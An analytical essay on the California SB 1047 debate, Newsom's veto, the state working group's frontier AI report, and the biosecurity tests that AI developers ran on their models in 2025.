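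Opponents replied that the bill would do immediate harm, whatever its benefits. CalChamber (2024) quotes Fei-Fei Li's warning that limits on open models would be a "death knell" for academic AI and that students would lose access to models they needed to study. She also objected to the requirement that developers be able to shut a model down. Wiener answered that this applied only to copies in the developer's possession. That answers her objection about shutdown, but not her fear that companies facing liability would stop releasing open models.

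In a letter to Wiener on 21 August, OpenAI argued that the federal government should handle AI risks to national security, and that the bill could slow innovation and drive talent out of the state. It did not claim that the danger was imaginary. Wiener and Gandhi both pointed out that Congress had passed almost no technology legislation for decades. They added that moving would not exempt a company, because the bill would cover any developer doing business in California.

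Lofgren and Eshoo instead proposed preventing CBRN attacks through federal controls on physical tools and materials. This fits the biology studies, which suggested that laboratory work was the harder part. But such controls are compatible with SB 1047's approach, and the existing ones had gaps. Chatbots in the MIT exercise had suggested ways around some DNA suppliers' checks. Controlling materials would also do nothing to stop cyberattacks, which require only computers.

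Eight House Democrats from California, including Lofgren, Eshoo and Ro Khanna, asked Newsom on 15 August to veto the bill if it passed. The San Francisco Chronicle (2024) reports that they said methods for understanding and regulating AI were still in their infancy and criticised the bill for prioritising extreme harms over deepfakes and disinformation. Wiener had already answered the second point by arguing that SB 1047 did not have to cover everything, because the Legislature had begun the session with more than 50 AI bills, about 30 were still alive, and several dealt with those problems.

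Other opponents relied heavily on Lofgren. The L.A. Area Chamber (2024) applauded her and repeated that the bill "overly emphasizes hypothetical risks". Nancy Pelosi cited Lofgren's letter when she called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed", in a statement reproduced by the Longterm Wiki. CalChamber then quoted Pelosi, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce cited Lofgren and Khanna in asking for a veto. None of these statements added a study to the one Lofgren had cited, though a legislator might have taken them for several independent judgements about the evidence.

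R Street's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* put the general objection most directly by opposing the "precautionary principle", the idea that someone introducing a technology should have to show it is safe. Its signatories argued that an early version of the bill would have made developers guarantee that nobody could misuse their models. The final version required only reasonable care.

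Whether waiting was the worse choice depends on how likely a critical harm was and how much the bill would have reduced that likelihood. Neither Lofgren nor Wiener estimated either one. The trials could not provide those estimates, and the forecasts covered when models might become dangerous, not how likely it was that someone would then use them to kill people.

### Would opponents fight a bill about fiction?

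At Esvelt's press conference, Wiener said that opponents called the bill "sci-fi" and asked why they would oppose something they believed was fiction. He answered that they knew the threat was real. Bengio and colleagues similarly wrote that if the risks were really science fiction, companies "should have no issue" with being responsible for mitigating them.

A developer could sincerely believe that no model would ever become dangerous and still oppose SB 1047, because the bill would have required it to write protocols, run tests and pay for audits even if that were true. Many opponents also had reasons unrelated to whether the danger was real, such as the bill's effect on open models or a preference for federal law.

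The argument is stronger for a law that makes companies pay only after a catastrophe. Anthropic made this point in July, when it suggested that its proposal should appeal to "honest skeptics", who could choose to take no precautions against risks they did not believe in. A company certain that its model could not cause a catastrophe should expect such a law to cost it very little. But it might still fear that a court would blame it for someone else's crime. CalChamber compared this to holding an engine's designer liable for a dangerous car that another company built with the engine.

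A narrower version of Wiener's argument succeeds. In July 2023, Google, Meta and OpenAI promised the White House that they would test their models for risks including biosecurity and cybersecurity. After that, they could hardly claim, as the Chamber of Progress did, that the risks had "no basis in reality". But a company can believe that a danger deserves testing and still oppose a particular law about it, which was roughly OpenAI's position.

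### The trials that nobody discussed

The controlled trials by RAND and OpenAI bore directly on the first premise, but neither committee analysis discussed them, and neither did the letters from Lofgren, Wiener, Anthropic, Gandhi, or Bengio and colleagues.

The two sides referred to the trials only indirectly, by citing documents that mentioned them. Kapoor and colleagues write in a footnote that both trials found language models do "not significantly increase" access to the information needed for an attack. This makes the results sound more conclusive than they were, because neither trial was large enough to rule out a moderate effect. Lofgren could have used that footnote to support her claim about scientific evidence, but she cited only the paper as a whole. On the other side, Wiener cited the NIST guide but didn't mention that it reported minimal help from models.

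Supporters used hacking research a little more. Gandhi told the House members that critical harms were "no longer purely hypothetical" and cited a recent study in which researchers had turned GPT-4 into a system with "rudimentary web-hacking capabilities". That description was fair, but rudimentary hacking falls far short of causing $500 million in damage. Gandhi also claimed that AI systems had already given practical assistance with acquiring biological weapons. Chatbots had discussed the subject with the MIT students and RAND's teams, but RAND judged that similar material was readily available online. Meta had published two uplift trials in July, the hacking trial with 62 employees and another on planning biological and chemical attacks, but these letters don't mention them either.

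OpenAI's results for o1 appeared on 12 September, after the Legislature had voted, so they could influence only Newsom's decision. At least one leading supporter, Bengio, used them. He told the *Financial Times* that, if OpenAI's models had reached medium risk for CBRN weapons, this reinforced the importance and urgency of legislation such as SB 1047. This was a stronger argument than most from August, because OpenAI had rated its previous flagship low and had published the results behind the change. But the medium rating reflected help for trained experts, while the bill's sponsors were most worried about help for ordinary people. An opponent could also have replied that OpenAI had tested its models, disclosed the risk and applied its own release policy without being legally required to.

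## What evidence did the governor ask for when he vetoed SB 1047?

In his veto message of 29 September 2024, Newsom agreed with Wiener that the state "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" before acting. He wanted developers to adopt safety protocols and "bad actors" to face severe, enforceable consequences. He disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve or thought California had no role in national security matters. He wrote that a California-only approach might well be warranted, especially if Congress did nothing, but that it had to be based on "empirical evidence and science".

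Some of the governor's objections concerned the evidence behind the bill, and others concerned which models it covered. The two kinds of objection call for different remedies, though people often conflate them.

### The objection to the evidence

Newsom refused to settle for a law that lacked "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He did not define the phrase, but it most naturally means measuring how fast models are gaining dangerous abilities, with the measurement repeated on each new generation so that legislators can see the trend. For biological weapons, that would have required a series of comparable trials, which the bill's supporters did not have. The closest evidence was OpenAI's recent "medium" CBRN rating for o1-preview, up from "low" for GPT-4o.

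Newsom did not mention that rating or any other test result, and he never referred to biological weapons, chemical weapons or hacking by name. He cited the guidance on national security risks that the US AI Safety Institute was developing, and state agencies' analyses of how AI might threaten California's critical infrastructure. Neither is a trajectory analysis, because guidance sets out what developers should do and a study of a power grid's weaknesses does not measure how quickly models are improving. He also listed threats to critical infrastructure among "current, rapidly evolving risks", next to deepfakes and online privacy. Attacks on critical infrastructure were one of the harms SB 1047 was meant to prevent, so on that point he seems to have accepted more of the bill's premise than his conclusion suggests.

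The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection later read this passage, fairly, as a demand that legislators deal with the evidence dilemma. Models' abilities can be measured before anyone uses them to do harm, so requiring evidence of a trend in abilities sets a lower bar than requiring evidence of actual harm. But Newsom did not say how steep a trend would have been enough for him to sign.

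### The objection to the design

Newsom also objected to SB 1047's scope. He wanted the state to judge models by their actual risks instead of by the bill's cost and computing thresholds. He argued that regulating only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous or more so.

The governor gave no example of a dangerous small model, though he could have cited MegaSyn, the drug-discovery program that generated 40,000 candidate toxic molecules. His objection about small models is hard to reconcile with his objection about evidence. It implies that the law should cover more models, and legislators knew even less about the dangers of hypothetical small models than about those of GPT-4's successors.

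Newsom also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. This objection makes sense for software that screens job applicants or sets bail, because the harm depends on where it is used. It makes much less sense for weapons. The man in the pathogen case used an ordinary chatbot at home, which is not a high-risk setting, and the danger came from what the model could do for anyone who asked.

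### How the two sides took the veto

In a statement from his office, Senator Scott Wiener complained that Newsom had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. He called any suggestion that the bill lacked a basis in empirical evidence "patently absurd". The first point was good, but the second was weaker, because Wiener supported it by saying that some of the world's leading AI experts had crafted the bill. That shows experts were worried, but not what they had measured. He added that the companies themselves acknowledged rapidly increasing risks, and that voluntary commitments are unenforceable and rarely work out well for the public.

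In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the blogger thezvi found it hard to reconcile the veto with Newsom's insistence that safety protocols "must be adopted", since the bill mainly required developers of $100 million models to write and follow such protocols. That description leaves out the audits, the penalties and the ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk. Still, Newsom's message contains no specific objection to any of those provisions.

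Newsom vetoed the bill, as Lofgren and seven other House Democrats had asked him to in August. His preference for acting on "demonstrable" and "known" risks was close to the language of Lofgren's letter to Wiener, but he did not adopt her view that the bill's subject belonged mainly to the federal government.

### The expert group and its methods

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that Fei-Fei Li and other researchers would help the state produce the missing "trajectory analysis", according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Li had criticized SB 1047 in August, warning that it would harm academic AI research. Her co-leads were Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes.

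In a December update, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models (2024) promised a draft, a comment period and a final report by summer 2025, and said the work would be the co-leads' own scholarship and would not represent their institutions. The 41-page draft came out on 18 March 2025. According to SiliconANGLE's *Report co-authored by Fei-Fei Li stresses need for AI regulations* (2025), its reviewers before publication included Yoshua Bengio, who had campaigned for SB 1047, and Ion Stoica, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, who had argued against the bill. More than 60 people and organisations commented on the draft. The California Governor's Office (2025) released the final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, on 17 June.

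The group ran no experiments. It relied on the International AI Safety Report, which 96 experts had written under Bengio's leadership, and on recent publications by AI companies and researchers. That report sorts risks by how much evidence there is for them. It finds clear, established evidence of harm from scams, fake sexual images and biased outputs. For AI-enabled hacking and biological attacks, it finds that the evidence is unclear but growing and that experts disagree about what it means.

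The group based most of its own argument on history. It compared AI with the early internet, tobacco and the energy industry, and more briefly with pesticides, building codes and seat belts. It defended this method by arguing that evidence-based policy does not have to wait for observed harm. For example, the group wrote that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do extensive damage.

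The comparison is weaker than it seems. People in the debate disagreed about whether a chatbot would make a pandemic or a collapse of the power grid more likely, and the physics of a bomb doesn't help answer that. Hardly anyone doubted that such disasters would be terrible. The group's example from energy policy is closer, because it involves forecasting. Researchers at ExxonMobil projected global warming decades ahead with 63 to 83 percent accuracy. But climate models rest on well-understood physics and scientists can check them against a long temperature record, while forecasts of AI capabilities have neither advantage.

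The group delivered only part of what Newsom had asked for. It described how models had improved since the veto, mainly because developers now let them use more computing power to reason about each question. It also recorded that experts disagreed about whether future progress would be slow, rapid or extremely rapid. But it did not chart any weapons or hacking ability over time. It noted that there were no common standards for measuring how much AI adds to what people can do, which made such a chart difficult to produce.

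### Marginal risk as a standard for policy

The group advised policymakers to "center their calculus" on marginal risk, measured against earlier technology such as search engines. Two of the three sources it cited for this, the paper by Kapoor and colleagues and the federal report on open models, were the ones Lofgren had used against SB 1047.

*A Path for Science and Evidence based AI Policy* (2024), a proposal from the month of the veto, also called for laboratory tests of whether models add significant marginal risk in areas such as cybersecurity, as part of an early-warning system. Regulators of nuclear energy and transport use the same approach, according to *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI. One advantage is that people can compare two risks even when they cannot put a probability on either. For example, nobody knows the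 chance of a biological attack next year, but researchers can still ask whether a chatbot improves an attacker's prospects.

As a standard for legislation, though, marginal risk needs a fixed baseline. GovAI considers it unusual to measure a company's marginal risk against its competitors. Suppose each new model makes a novice 5 percent more capable than the best model already on the market. Every developer could truthfully report a small marginal risk, but after ten such releases the novice would be 63 percent more capable than at the start. Using search engines as the baseline, which the group mentions, avoids this problem as long as policymakers do not later count older chatbots among the technologies to which society has become accustomed.

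Marginal risk is also of little use in deciding whether an increase is worth preventing without an estimate of the existing risk. If the yearly chance of an attack that kills a million people were 1 in 10,000, a model that raised it by 10 percent would add an expected ten deaths a year. If the chance were 1 in 10 million, the same model would add an expected one death every hundred years. An uplift study can at best estimate the proportional increase, and the group did not propose a way to estimate the existing risk.

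### What tobacco companies knew

The group based its case for disclosure mainly on the history of cigarettes. By the 1950s outside researchers had strong evidence that smoking caused lung cancer. The tobacco companies had confirmed the harm in their own research, but in public they emphasised doubt, and they paid for research that would prolong it. The first federal rule, in 1966, required one mild warning sentence on each packet. Much of what the companies had known came out only through lawsuits, which ended in a 1998 settlement. The group put the settlement payments at $200 to $240 billion over 25 years.

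The group drew a parallel in who holds the information. AI developers know more than anyone else about their models' abilities and risks, partly because they test them before release. It cited the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scored 14 major developers on what they made public. The developers averaged 47 percent for disclosing risks, 31 percent for disclosing how they reduced those risks, and 15 percent for disclosing their models' effects on society.

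The group therefore wanted developers to disclose their safety practices, their security against theft and the results of tests they run before release. It also wanted them to disclose who did the testing, how much access and time the testers had, and whether the developer was paying them. Because companies could not be the only judges of their own products, it recommended legal protection for independent researchers and whistleblowers, and a system for reporting incidents. It expected the cost to be modest, since companies already produce much of this information for themselves. SB 53 later adopted most of this advice.

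Stephen Casper and colleagues had made a similar argument in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), which the group cited. They argued that governments that want evidence-based policy should first regulate to help people identify and study the risks. This partly answers Newsom's objection to SB 1047. A governor who vetoes a bill for lack of evidence has some reason to sign one that would produce that evidence, and disclosure rules do less damage than a ban on release if the danger turns out to be small.

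The group said it was not accusing AI companies of behaving like tobacco companies, but some commenters thought it should not have made the comparison. They pointed out that AI companies voluntarily publish system cards and safety policies and invite outsiders to attack their models. Tobacco companies denied a harm that outside scientists had demonstrated, while AI companies often warned about a harm that outsiders had not yet confirmed.

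But voluntary disclosure can stop. In April, the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties nonprofit, told the group that some companies had begun to publish less under competitive pressure (CDT, 2025). It cited press reports that Google had released Gemini models without the safety reports it had promised in 2023.

### Which models should the rules cover?

The group partly agreed with Newsom's objection to SB 1047's threshold. It argued that training compute is a poor proxy for risk because training methods keep getting more efficient and the measure doesn't account for how many people use a model. DeepSeek's R1, released months after the veto, had shown that developers could reach a given level of performance with less compute. The group concluded that policymakers should not rely on training compute alone, though it could serve as an easy first filter.

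A threshold based on test results would come closer to the "actual risks" in the veto message. The group considered this promising but saw practical problems. A developer knows its computing budget before training but gets test results only afterwards, too late for any duty that should apply during training. Outsiders would also have to agree on which tests to trust. If companies decide for themselves whether a law covers them, many may conclude that it doesn't, as the group thought had happened with an earlier AI rule in New York.

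### From the March draft to the June report

According to SiliconANGLE, the draft described an "inconclusive level of evidence" about AI's potential use in cyberattacks and biological weapons. The final version keeps the word "inconclusive" and the warning that inaction could be extremely harmful if the most extreme risks are real. But it attributes the claims about those risks to people "whose analysis points to" them, where the draft referred to "those who speculate" about them.

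The main addition is several paragraphs of new evidence, which open with the statement that evidence of models contributing to CBRN risks "for novices", and to the danger of losing control of AI, had grown even since the March draft. Legislators' own staff had described the risks less strongly three weeks earlier, when the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *Automated Decision Systems and Frontier Models* (2025) called the risks of frontier models "speculative and remote" for the moment, though possibly catastrophic.

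On CBRN weapons and hacking, the group cited five system cards or model cards from developers and one outside test, the Virology Capabilities Test by Jasper Götting and colleagues.

| Evidence cited | What the group took from it | Before or after the draft? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI on deep research, February 2025 | Medium risk for CBRN, cybersecurity and model autonomy | Before |
| Anthropic on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | "Substantial probability" that its next model would need stronger CBRN safeguards | Before |
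| Google on Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025 | Passed an alert threshold; later versions might significantly help with major cyberattacks | After |
| OpenAI on o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | Models "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats | After |
| Virology Capabilities Test, 2025 | o3 outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists | After |
| Anthropic on Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Added safeguards because it could not rule out that they were needed; the model helped users seek dual-use biological knowledge and nuclear-grade uranium | After |

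Less of this was new than the opening sentence suggests. Two of the six documents are older than the draft. OpenAI had already given o1-preview the same "medium" rating for CBRN in September 2024, although its cybersecurity rating had since risen from low. In the passage the group quoted, OpenAI noted that it was repeating its "on the cusp" warning from February. The main developments on CBRN weapons since March were therefore the virology score and Anthropic's safeguards.

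Neither shows that a novice does better with a model than with a search engine. The virology result compares a model with experts. Anthropic described its decision as "precautionary and provisional", which Ho and Berg (2025) quoted in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* four days before the group published its final report. Being unable to rule out a danger is a sensible reason for a company to add safeguards, but it reflects the limits of the company's tests. The group had advised policymakers to judge models by marginal risk, and none of the six findings, as it presented them, measured it.

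The group acknowledged that it depended on developers, introducing the list as what companies' "own reporting" revealed. It is unclear how much to discount such reports. A company that admits its product might help someone make a weapon invites regulation and bad publicity, so the admission deserves some weight. But a warning that a model is alarmingly capable also advertises the model. The outside test was not entirely disinterested either, because its co-author Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, whose advocacy arm had co-sponsored SB 1047.

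CDT had warned about this kind of evidence in its comments on the draft. It argued that summaries such as "low" or "medium" risk have limited value by themselves, and that outsiders cannot assume a company's tests are rigorous, even when the company acted in good faith. It wanted developers to publish enough detail for independent experts to repeat the tests. The final version still put a set of "medium" ratings first in its list. The group did acknowledge elsewhere that tests of AI models were still "nascent and ad hoc", which supports its case for disclosure better than its claim about novices.

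Hacking received less attention. The sentence about growing evidence does not mention it, although Google's warning about cyberattacks was at least as specific as the biological warnings. Google's threshold was a model that cut the cost of major attacks to a tenth or less.

### Criticism of the group's advice

The draft pleased people who had been on opposite sides in 2024. Dean Ball, a researcher who had welcomed the veto, called it a "promising step", and Wiener began considering which recommendations to put into SB 53. Anthropic agreed that transparency could be an inexpensive way to build up evidence. A representative of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, told CalMatters that the working group had tried not to duplicate existing law.

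Critics who wanted more regulation thought this agreement had come too easily. Jonathan Mehta Stein of the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy told CalMatters that the draft mainly urged the state to "wait and see" and could stall bills on harms already documented. Bloomberg Law's *AI Safety Advocates Split on Governor Newsom Panel's Report* (2025) describes a similar division among groups worried about catastrophic harm. Some backed the proposals, including third-party risk assessments, and others wanted tougher rules to hold companies accountable.

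Stein's description is not quite accurate, since the group warned that the opportunity to regulate might not last. Its example was the early internet. Experts had written about weak security as early as 1976, and in 1988 a student's program got out of control and compromised 5 to 10 percent of all connected computers within a day. By the time the network became commercial, its flaws were hard to remove. But Stein had a point about the remedy, because the group recommended acting soon to gather information and gave much less guidance on how the state should respond if that information were alarming. The group conceded in the final version that transparency is often insufficient without ways to verify what companies disclose, and that transparency does not by itself repair harm.

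Other commenters doubted that California had the technical staff to regulate AI, and a few doubted that meaningful oversight was possible. Some thought the historical cases were one-sided because they mostly showed regulation succeeding. The group summarised these criticisms and kept most of its positions, but added more on incentives for companies and on avoiding rules that duplicate those of other jurisdictions.

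CDT's most practical criticism was that the draft left out pre-release assessments by independent bodies, like those the US and UK AI institutes were already carrying out. In the final version, the drafting group asked developers to disclose how rigorous and independent any such testing was, and suggested that states could draw on the federal institute's expertise. It did not recommend that California require the testing.

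## What did the tests of 2025 add?

In the year between Newsom's veto of SB 1047 and the final votes on SB 53, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each released a model with added safeguards against helping people make biological weapons. Each company added them because it could no longer rule out, from its tests, that its model could give a novice that help, though none had shown that it could. Models also improved at hacking, but neither OpenAI nor Google judged that any of its models had crossed its hacking threshold, and Anthropic had not set such a threshold.

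### The Virology Capabilities Test

The biosecurity group SecureBio built the Virology Capabilities Test to measure how well a model can troubleshoot laboratory work on viruses. The test has 279 questions, 172 of which need an image, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which uses it on a later model. Virologists wrote and reviewed the questions and left out explicitly hazardous material. According to Ho and Berg, the writers wanted practical questions that people could not answer by searching the internet. Expert virologists who could go online averaged 22.1 percent on questions from their own specialities. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, scored 44 percent, according to *Biological weapons development* on TakeOverBench, a website that tracks such results.

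The experts' score looks low partly because of how the test is marked. In the hardest version, a solver must choose every correct statement and no incorrect one. If a question has five statements, someone who judges each one correctly 75 percent of the time will get the whole question right only about 24 percent of the time. Someone who is right 85 percent of the time will score about 44 percent. A model can therefore score about twice as high as the experts while judging individual statements only moderately better.

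The human score also depends on the choice of questions and format. OpenAI used 350 unpublished virology questions from SecureBio, on which the average human scored 40 percent. Every model in OpenAI's comparison scored higher, including GPT-4o, which OpenAI had rated low for CBRN risk in 2024. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 had also passed the human score of 22.1 percent, and Anthropic released it in February 2025 without the stronger safeguards. Beating virologists on a written test was therefore not what prompted either company to act.

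Ho and Berg still considered this the most informative of the three public tests that developers used most. Another, LAB-Bench, includes questions made by inserting errors into published laboratory procedures, although a real attacker could look up the correct version. The third, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, reminded them of a science quiz. They argued that a low score on such tests is reassuring but a high score is hard to interpret.

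### The trial behind Anthropic's decision

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the two models describes a controlled uplift trial. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other groups also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

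| Group | Average score | Compared with internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | 1 |
| Internet and Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 times |
| Internet and Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 times |

This is a much larger effect than RAND or OpenAI found in their trials of 2023's models. Its certainty is unclear because Anthropic's description of the trial doesn't specify whether the margins are standard deviations or standard errors. If they are standard deviations, which measure the spread of individual scores, the gap between Opus 4 and the internet is very unlikely to be due to chance. If they are standard errors, the gap is about two standard errors wide, which is borderline by the usual standard for statistical significance.

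Before comparing the result with its policy, Anthropic had set 2.8 times as the highest acceptable uplift and expected an uplift of 5 times or more to create significant additional risk. Opus 4 fell just below the lower threshold. If the control group had averaged 22.5 percent instead of 25, the same plans would have put the uplift at 2.8 times, and the average of a group of 8 to 10 people can easily vary by that much. Anthropic concluded that the result was too close to the threshold to rule out the danger.

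The upper line is harder to interpret. Ho and Berg pointed out that five times the control group's score of 25 percent is 125 percent, which is impossible if scores stop at 100, and that Anthropic published neither the range of possible scores nor the marking scheme. Anthropic's alternative criterion, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, has the same problem if it means a gain of 80 percentage points, which would raise the control group's score to 105 percent.

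Even with Opus 4, every participant made mistakes that the graders counted as critical failures. Anthropic also warned that a written plan is a weak proxy for a real attempt, which requires materials, practical skill and persistence. But hardly anyone else was collecting such evidence. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), a July comparison of seven companies, lists a trial only for Anthropic. It evidently left out older models, since OpenAI and Meta had published trials in 2024.

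### How a score crosses a threshold

Anthropic's policy requires stronger safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3, once a model can significantly help people with a basic technical background obtain, make or use CBRN weapons. No single test measures that, so Anthropic used about ten biological tests and set a threshold for most of them. Most were "rule-out" tests, in which a low score shows that the model is not dangerous in the relevant way. "Rule-in" tests, which are meant to show that a model is dangerous, are harder to run because they usually require human volunteers.

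| Test of Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic's line | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift trial | Acceptable up to 2.8 times; significant added risk from 5 times | 2.53 times |
| Two long virology tasks, five attempts each | Below 50% rules the danger out; above 80% rules it in | 83% and 72% |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Experts' average of 22.1% | Above it |
| 33 questions about biological weapons | Better than experts on 27 | Better than experts on 17 |
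| Four sets of laboratory questions from LAB-Bench | As good as humans on all four | As good on three |

The results were mixed. The model scored above the rule-in line on one of the long virology tasks but fell well short on the weapons questions. It did slightly worse on those than Claude Sonnet 3.7, which had beaten experts on 18 of them. Anthropic considered that test unreliable because humans marked the answers. Deloitte's specialists questioned the model for three days and reported substantially more risk at some stages of acquiring a weapon, but also errors that would have stopped many attackers.

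People therefore had to decide what the scores meant as a whole. One internal team at Anthropic ran the tests and wrote a report, and a second team criticised it. The Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive then made the decision. To be cautious, the report used the highest score any version of the model achieved during training.

Anthropic explains that its rules require stronger safeguards when a model reaches a threshold, and also when the company has not yet determined that the model is far enough below it.

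Anthropic made part of the decision to release Opus 4 under stronger safeguards before it had the test results. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that, after releasing Claude Sonnet 3.7, the company decided to protect its next most advanced model even if it had not yet determined that this was necessary. It wanted to be ready in time and to gain experience with the new measures, which it might withdraw if further testing showed that Opus 4 did not need them. The release under these safeguards is therefore weaker evidence of danger than it may have seemed to legislators who heard that a company had "triggered" its own threshold.

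The decision also provides little evidence about chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons, which both bills covered. Anthropic ran no chemical tests of its own and relied on the UK and US government institutes. The US National Nuclear Security Administration had been testing Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks since February 2024, but the company did not publish the results.

### OpenAI's decision on ChatGPT agent

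In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web, run code and carry out tasks for a user. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that the company treated it as "High" in biology and chemistry. OpenAI used that rating for models that could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm, but said it had no "definitive evidence" that ChatGPT agent could do so.

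OpenAI had described its earlier models as on the cusp of the threshold. Each improvement since then looked minor by itself, but OpenAI believed that several together could take a model across. Counting the small increases together avoids the moving-baseline problem with marginal risk.

The test results themselves were not dramatic:

- On 108 questions about what had gone wrong in a laboratory procedure, the agent did better than OpenAI's other models but still scored below the median expert's 42 percent.
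- On a test of practical know-how, every model beat 80 percent of the experts with doctorates. None reached the 80 percent that the experts scored by consensus.
- SecureBio gave the agent ten very hard biology questions that depended on searching the literature. It answered four, while o3 had averaged 1.5.
- On 15 hard questions from the Virology Capabilities Test, the agent failed, as o3 had.

Seven outside experts also spent three to five hours each with a version of the model that did not refuse dangerous requests. They thought it could cut days of research to minutes and would help graduate students and scientists from other fields the most. An undergraduate would still need laboratory skills and judgement. The model gave some wrong details that could set a partly experienced person back by months and cost thousands of dollars.

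OpenAI had not run an uplift trial on the agent, so it relied on experts' predictions about novices. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group recommended the High rating and later found the safeguards sufficient. In August, OpenAI gave the reasoning version of GPT-5 the same rating.

### Google's early warnings

Google calls its capability thresholds "critical capability levels" and sets an alert threshold well below each. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*, an alert means a model might reach the critical level before the next round of tests. A model reaches the first critical level for CBRN weapons if it helps someone with few resources enough to substantially increase their ability to cause mass casualties.

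In *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had not reached that level or its alert threshold. The model gave "incremental uplift" over an ordinary search by bringing together scattered procedures, but it did not consistently get a user through the steps where an attack was most likely to fail.

On 1 August, Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) reported that a more capable version had passed the alert threshold. Google had not yet decided whether the model had also reached the critical level, so it added safeguards, which its Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed before release. The main evidence came from eight internal and seven external experts. Like OpenAI's experts, they predicted how much the model would help attackers, in this case by improving their chances and saving them time, rather than observing people try. They expected substantial uplift at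 some stages compared with web searches, though they disagreed about how likely an attack was to succeed without the model.

Google compared its model with a world without generative AI, and Anthropic compared its model with the tools available in 2023. Both baselines fit SB 53's exclusion for public information, and neither changes as chatbots improve.

### "Cannot rule out" does not mean "can"

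In 2023, a chatbot's low score on a written test could rule out the danger that it would help a novice. By mid-2025, a model might outscore experts whether or not it would help a novice, so a high score could not show which models would. A company could then truthfully report that it was unable to rule out the danger, even if the danger had not grown. For example, after Claude Sonnet 3.7's score on the Virology Capabilities Test, Anthropic considered the test no longer informative.

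The companies' statements still had some basis. Several tests other than quizzes, including the uplift trial and the long virology tasks, also gave more worrying results. Ho and Berg concluded that the tests gave no strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons, but that they made this plausible, which largely justified Anthropic's precaution.

Fortune (2025) reported that the High rating "means the model can provide meaningful assistance" to novices, although OpenAI had said it lacked definitive evidence of this.

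By their own accounts, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could not have met SB 1047's original "reasonably exclude" standard for these models, at least for biology. A law that required proof of the danger before it applied would not have covered any of the three companies.

The ratings also gave legislators reason to ask how good OpenAI's safeguards were. According to *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, a LessWrong post, the company was for the first time calling a product safe because of its safeguards and not just because the model lacked dangerous abilities.

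OpenAI reported that the model's own training led it to give safe answers to 88 percent of difficult prompts written by specialists with relevant doctorates. As further safeguards, a filter caught 96 percent of conversations about biology, and a second model caught 84 percent of the dangerous answers in a deliberately hard set. If all three rates held at once, about 2 in 100 of the difficult prompts would still get an unsafe answer, though this is a rough estimate because OpenAI measured each layer on different material. The company also relied on human reviewers and account bans, reasoning that an attacker would have to keep asking for weeks or months.

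Anthropic added models that monitor conversations and block harmful answers as Claude writes them. At first these covered only biological weapons. The new safeguards blocked every harmful answer when Anthropic repeated a set of biology prompts, but outsiders in its reward program for finding ways around them had already found a few that were potentially effective.

### Could outsiders check the results?

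Ho and Berg examined eight companies and found no published information on biological testing from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek. Anthropic had reported ten biological tests for Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI had reported four for o3 and o4-mini. Each company mostly ran its own tests, so nobody could say how o4-mini would have done in Anthropic's uplift trial, although it was about as capable in general as Claude Opus 4. Ho and Berg also thought companies had an incentive to test too little, since a bad result brings extra work, and they trusted outside testers more.

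The developers' main reply was that publishing the details could help attackers. Anthropic withheld some thresholds and results but shared its full assessment with outside testers. Google did not disclose the attack scenarios behind its ratings. Ho and Berg accepted part of this argument. But an attacker would gain nothing from learning whether Anthropic's scores were capped at 100 percent, and readers need to know that to interpret the trial.

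Anthropic agreed with critics that quizzes reveal little about real risk. It ran uplift trials because, it argued, researchers should study real people in situations close to the threat and compare the model with the easiest alternative, the internet.

Another complaint was that model cards came out late. On 9 April, Fortune (2025) reported that Google had still not published a model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and that OpenAI had published its card for deep research weeks after releasing the product. Google replied that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". That may well have been true, but nobody outside Google could check it until the report appeared.

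None of the companies' tests involved laboratory work, which many sceptics see as the real obstacle. Ho and Berg thought the sceptics were probably exaggerating the importance of manual skill, but agreed that only laboratory experiments could show how much it matters. Anthropic was also uncertain and had funded longer studies of hands-on skill. Results from a controlled laboratory trial arrived only in 2026, after SB 53 had become law.

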